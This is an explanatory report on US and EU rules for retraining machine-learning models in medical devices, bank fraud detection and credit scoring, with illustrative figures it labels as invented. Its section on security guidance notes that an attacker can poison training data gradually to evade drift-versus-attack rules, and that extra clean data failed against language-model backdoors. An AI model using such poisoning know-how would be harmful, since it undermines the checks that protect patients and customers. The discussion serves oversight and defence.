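The payment company can decide for itself when an emergency justifies a shorter test, but the manufacturer of a medical device may need a regulator's permission before it changes a model at all. If the regulator reviews every retrained version, doctors keep using an outdated model during each review. Reviewing only the first version avoids that delay, but then nobody outside the company examines the later ones, which may behave very differently from the first after a few years.

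Under US rules for medical devices and EU rules for high-risk AI, a manufacturer can describe planned changes before the first sale, and later versions that follow the description do not need a new review. US bank regulators let banks decide whether a changed model needs a new review.

### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls such a description a predetermined change control plan. According to McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*, a plan spares the manufacturer from filing a new application for each significant change to a device. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) considers plans particularly useful for devices that are meant to evolve.

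The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) sets out a plan in which the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their effects. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application to sell the device.

A hypothetical device looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and advises clinics which patients to send to a specialist. As clinics buy new cameras, the photographs change and the model becomes less accurate. The manufacturer's plan might read as follows.

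| Part of the plan | Contents |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | Retrain up to four times a year on photographs from adult patients, including those taken with two new camera models. Keep the same type of model, inputs and advice. |
| Method | Have three specialists label each photograph. Test each version on 5,000 stored patients whose results the developers cannot see. Release it only if it catches at least 90 percent of disease overall and 87 percent on each camera model. |
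| Effects | New photographs should improve results on the new cameras but could worsen them on old ones. The separate limit for each camera reduces this risk. |

The manufacturer could not use this plan to add children's photographs and offer the device for children, to teach the model to find a second disease, or to replace the specialists' labels with feedback from clinics. It also could not lower the limit to 85 percent to release a version that catches 86 percent of disease on one camera. The ordinary rules apply to such changes, and *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the FDA explains when a change still requires a new application.

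The manufacturer could use the same training software in all these cases, and whether the plan covers a run may depend only on whose photographs and labels went into it. The manufacturer therefore needs a reliable record of where its training data came from. The plan requires a test of each version before release, so a device that updated itself after every photograph would not fit it.

The FDA's guidance is not legally binding, as the law firm Knobbe Martens points out, so a manufacturer could propose a plan in another form. But a plan removes the need for a new application only for the changes it describes.

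### High-risk AI in the European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it, to complete a conformity assessment before the first sale, showing that the system meets standards for accuracy, security and other qualities. Under Article 43(4), a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment.

Under the AI Act, a modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up copy of the Act). For systems that continue to learn after sale, Article 43(4) says that changes the provider settled at the initial assessment and recorded in the technical documentation do not count as substantial.

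Unplanned retraining is therefore a substantial modification only if it also affects the system's purpose or its compliance with the Act. But accuracy is one of the Act's requirements, so a provider that left retraining out of its documents might have to argue for every version that the change was not substantial. It is safer to describe the retraining at the start.

Article 15 deals with two dangers of retraining. One is a feedback loop, in which a system's biased outputs shape the data it later learns from. For example, if a credit-scoring model rejects everyone from one district, the lender never learns which of them would have repaid. Providers of systems that keep learning must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible. A lender could approve a small random share of the applicants it would normally reject, as fraud teams do with suspicious payments.

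Article 15 also requires providers to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning, meaning attempts to manipulate the training data or any pre-trained components. It doesn't set a hold period or a retraining interval, so providers must choose and justify their own controls. Under this year's amendments, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a system also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it meets certain conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products.

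None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for credit assessment, now have until 2 December 2027, and systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028 (both examples are from the National Law Review). The Act's list of stand-alone systems excludes those that detect financial fraud, so the payment company's detector probably would not be high-risk.

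Systems already on sale when the new regulation's duties begin can stay on the market without meeting its requirements until their design changes significantly. They must then meet all the requirements, including the conformity assessment. It is less clear whether ordinary retraining counts as a significant change. Retraining with the same code and inputs arguably leaves the design unchanged, while adding a new input probably changes it. A provider that never went through an initial assessment also had no chance to plan its changes in one, so it may put off useful improvements to avoid the full requirements.

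It is also uncertain which of the AI Act's requirements will fully apply to diagnostic models. Their manufacturers will follow the assessment procedure in medical-device law, with the Act's requirements added to it. But the European Commission can limit those requirements, including the ones on poisoning, where product law already gives equal protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify where.

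### Model changes at US banks

For 15 years, US banks followed guidance on model risk known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it and a 2021 statement on models that detect money laundering. Two other bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, issued the same text. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew a handbook on model risk and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring. A retraining policy that still cites any of the replaced or withdrawn documents is out of date.

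The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers conventional machine learning but excludes generative AI and AI agents. Its standards are not enforceable, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from them. Regulators may still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

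Banks generally validate a model before first using it. How often they revalidate it depends partly on how often and how much it changes. The 2011 guidance called for a review of each model at least once a year, but the new text sets no interval. A bank that retrains every night must therefore decide for itself whether each version needs validation.

The regulators also recommend "effective challenge", which means critical review by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have the standing to get changes made. A bank that retrains a fraud detector every day could not organise such a review each time, so it would be more practical for the experts to examine the retraining process, including the choice of data and the limits in the release gate. They would repeat the review when engineers change the process or when the model's results move outside agreed limits. This would work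 much like an FDA plan, except that the bank would approve the plan itself.

In an urgent case, a bank may use a model before validation is complete. The Federal Reserve suggests telling the people affected about the model's limitations and either restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. The payment company's emergency releases, which go first to a small share of payments and expire after three days, would fit this approach.

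Fixed rules without a statistical basis do not count as models, so the guidance would not apply to a bank's hastily written rule that blocks every card from one country. The bank would need to include such rules in its own testing policy.

Many banks buy models from suppliers that may not reveal their code or data. The regulators still recommend that the bank or an outside expert validate the model and that the bank keep monitoring it. If the payment company sold its fraud scores to a bank and retrained daily, the version that the bank validated would be replaced the next day. The bank could require notice of each release and send the same test payments to every new version, which would reveal large changes without access to the model itself.

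### Security guidance that covers drift and poisoning

*AI Data Security* (2025) is advice for organisations across industries, especially defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. The US National Security Agency wrote it with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

The agencies recommend regular retraining to deal with drift, but leave the interval to each organisation. They also recommend that the owner store training data in a signed database that keeps a record of every change, and clean the data before every training run. The owner should check the database's certificate at the start of each run and stop the run if the check fails. A company that retrains daily would have to automate most of these steps.

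The agencies consider it necessary to verify and validate a model again whenever new data or user feedback enters it. Taken literally, this would rule out the payment company's incremental updates, because they would require a million validations a day.

The NSA and its partners are less convincing on how to tell drift from poisoning. They write that gradual changes are more likely to be drift, while abrupt and dramatic ones are more likely to be an attack. This may be true of most incidents, but an attacker who knows the rule can poison the data gradually, as in the Boiling Frog attack.

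Harmless drift can also be sudden, as in the agencies' example of a data source that switches from miles to kilometres. Someone should therefore find out where unusual data came from before deciding whether to train on it, however quickly it appeared.

The agencies also suggest adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples. This would help against an attack that works by shifting an average, but it did not help in the backdoor experiments with language models.

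### Who approves the next version

The table compares the rules for retrained diagnostic models, fraud detectors and credit-scoring models. The EU rows show the rules as they will stand once the postponed duties apply.

| Model and change | Who approves the new version | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| US diagnostic model, change within the plan | The manufacturer, under a plan reviewed by the FDA | The tests and limits in the plan |
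| US diagnostic model, significant change outside the plan | The FDA | A new application |
| EU diagnostic model, planned change | The manufacturer | The documents from the initial assessment |
| EU diagnostic model, substantial modification | Usually an independent assessment body | A new conformity assessment |
| EU credit-scoring model, substantial modification | The provider itself | A new conformity assessment |
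| EU fraud detector | The company, since the system is probably not high-risk | Whatever tests the company chooses |
| Fraud detector at a large US bank | The bank, with independent reviewers | Tests, monitoring and a comparison of the model's outputs with what happened |

The joint security guidance adds checks in every row but names nobody who must approve the result. For routine retraining, none of these rules requires an outsider to examine the new version before release. They differ mainly in whether an outsider has examined the tests that the version must pass.

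### Faster updates and cumulative change

Suppose clinics use the eye-disease device on 100,000 patients a year, of whom 5,000 have the disease. The share of these cases the device catches falls by 0.2 percentage points for each month its training data ages. The manufacturer retrains every three months and needs one month for training and testing. All these figures are invented.

With an approved plan, the newest training data is 2.5 months old on average, and its age causes the device to miss 25 patients a year. If each version had to wait five more months for a review, the average age would be 7.5 months and the device would miss 75 patients a year because of it. The plan would therefore prevent 50 missed diagnoses a year. The real difference could be larger, because a manufacturer that has to pay for an application each time will probably retrain less often.

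But a review could also prevent harm by catching a bad version that the manufacturer's own tests missed. Suppose this happened with one version in ten, or 0.4 versions a year. The reviews would then prevent as much harm as they cause only if each bad version would have missed another 125 patients. To miss that many, its detection rate would have to be 10 percentage points lower for a full three months. With these figures, the plan is better unless the manufacturer's tests are poor.

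Under the plan, many permitted changes can add up to a model that the regulator might have rejected. If the original version caught 95 percent of disease cases, later versions could fall to 90 percent and still pass, doubling missed cases from 250 to 500 a year. A plan could prevent this by also comparing each version with the original.

Other gradual changes are harder to limit. If the manufacturer retrains every three months on the last two years of photographs, the eighth new version is trained on none of the photographs used for the model that the FDA reviewed. The patients may also have changed as more clinics buy the device. A new version could still pass the test on the 5,000 stored patients while doing worse on current ones. A gradually poisoned version could pass in the same way, especially if the attacker knows the limits. The manufacturer has to assess the effects of its changes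 before it makes them, so it can only predict how they will combine.

Monitoring after release could reveal some of this. The AI Act requires providers to have a monitoring plan, and the Commission must publish guidance and a template for one by 2 September 2027. Regulators could also approve a change plan for a limited time, such as two years or eight versions, and then compare the current model with the original on recent patients. The manufacturer could keep releasing new versions during that review if the old plan stayed valid.
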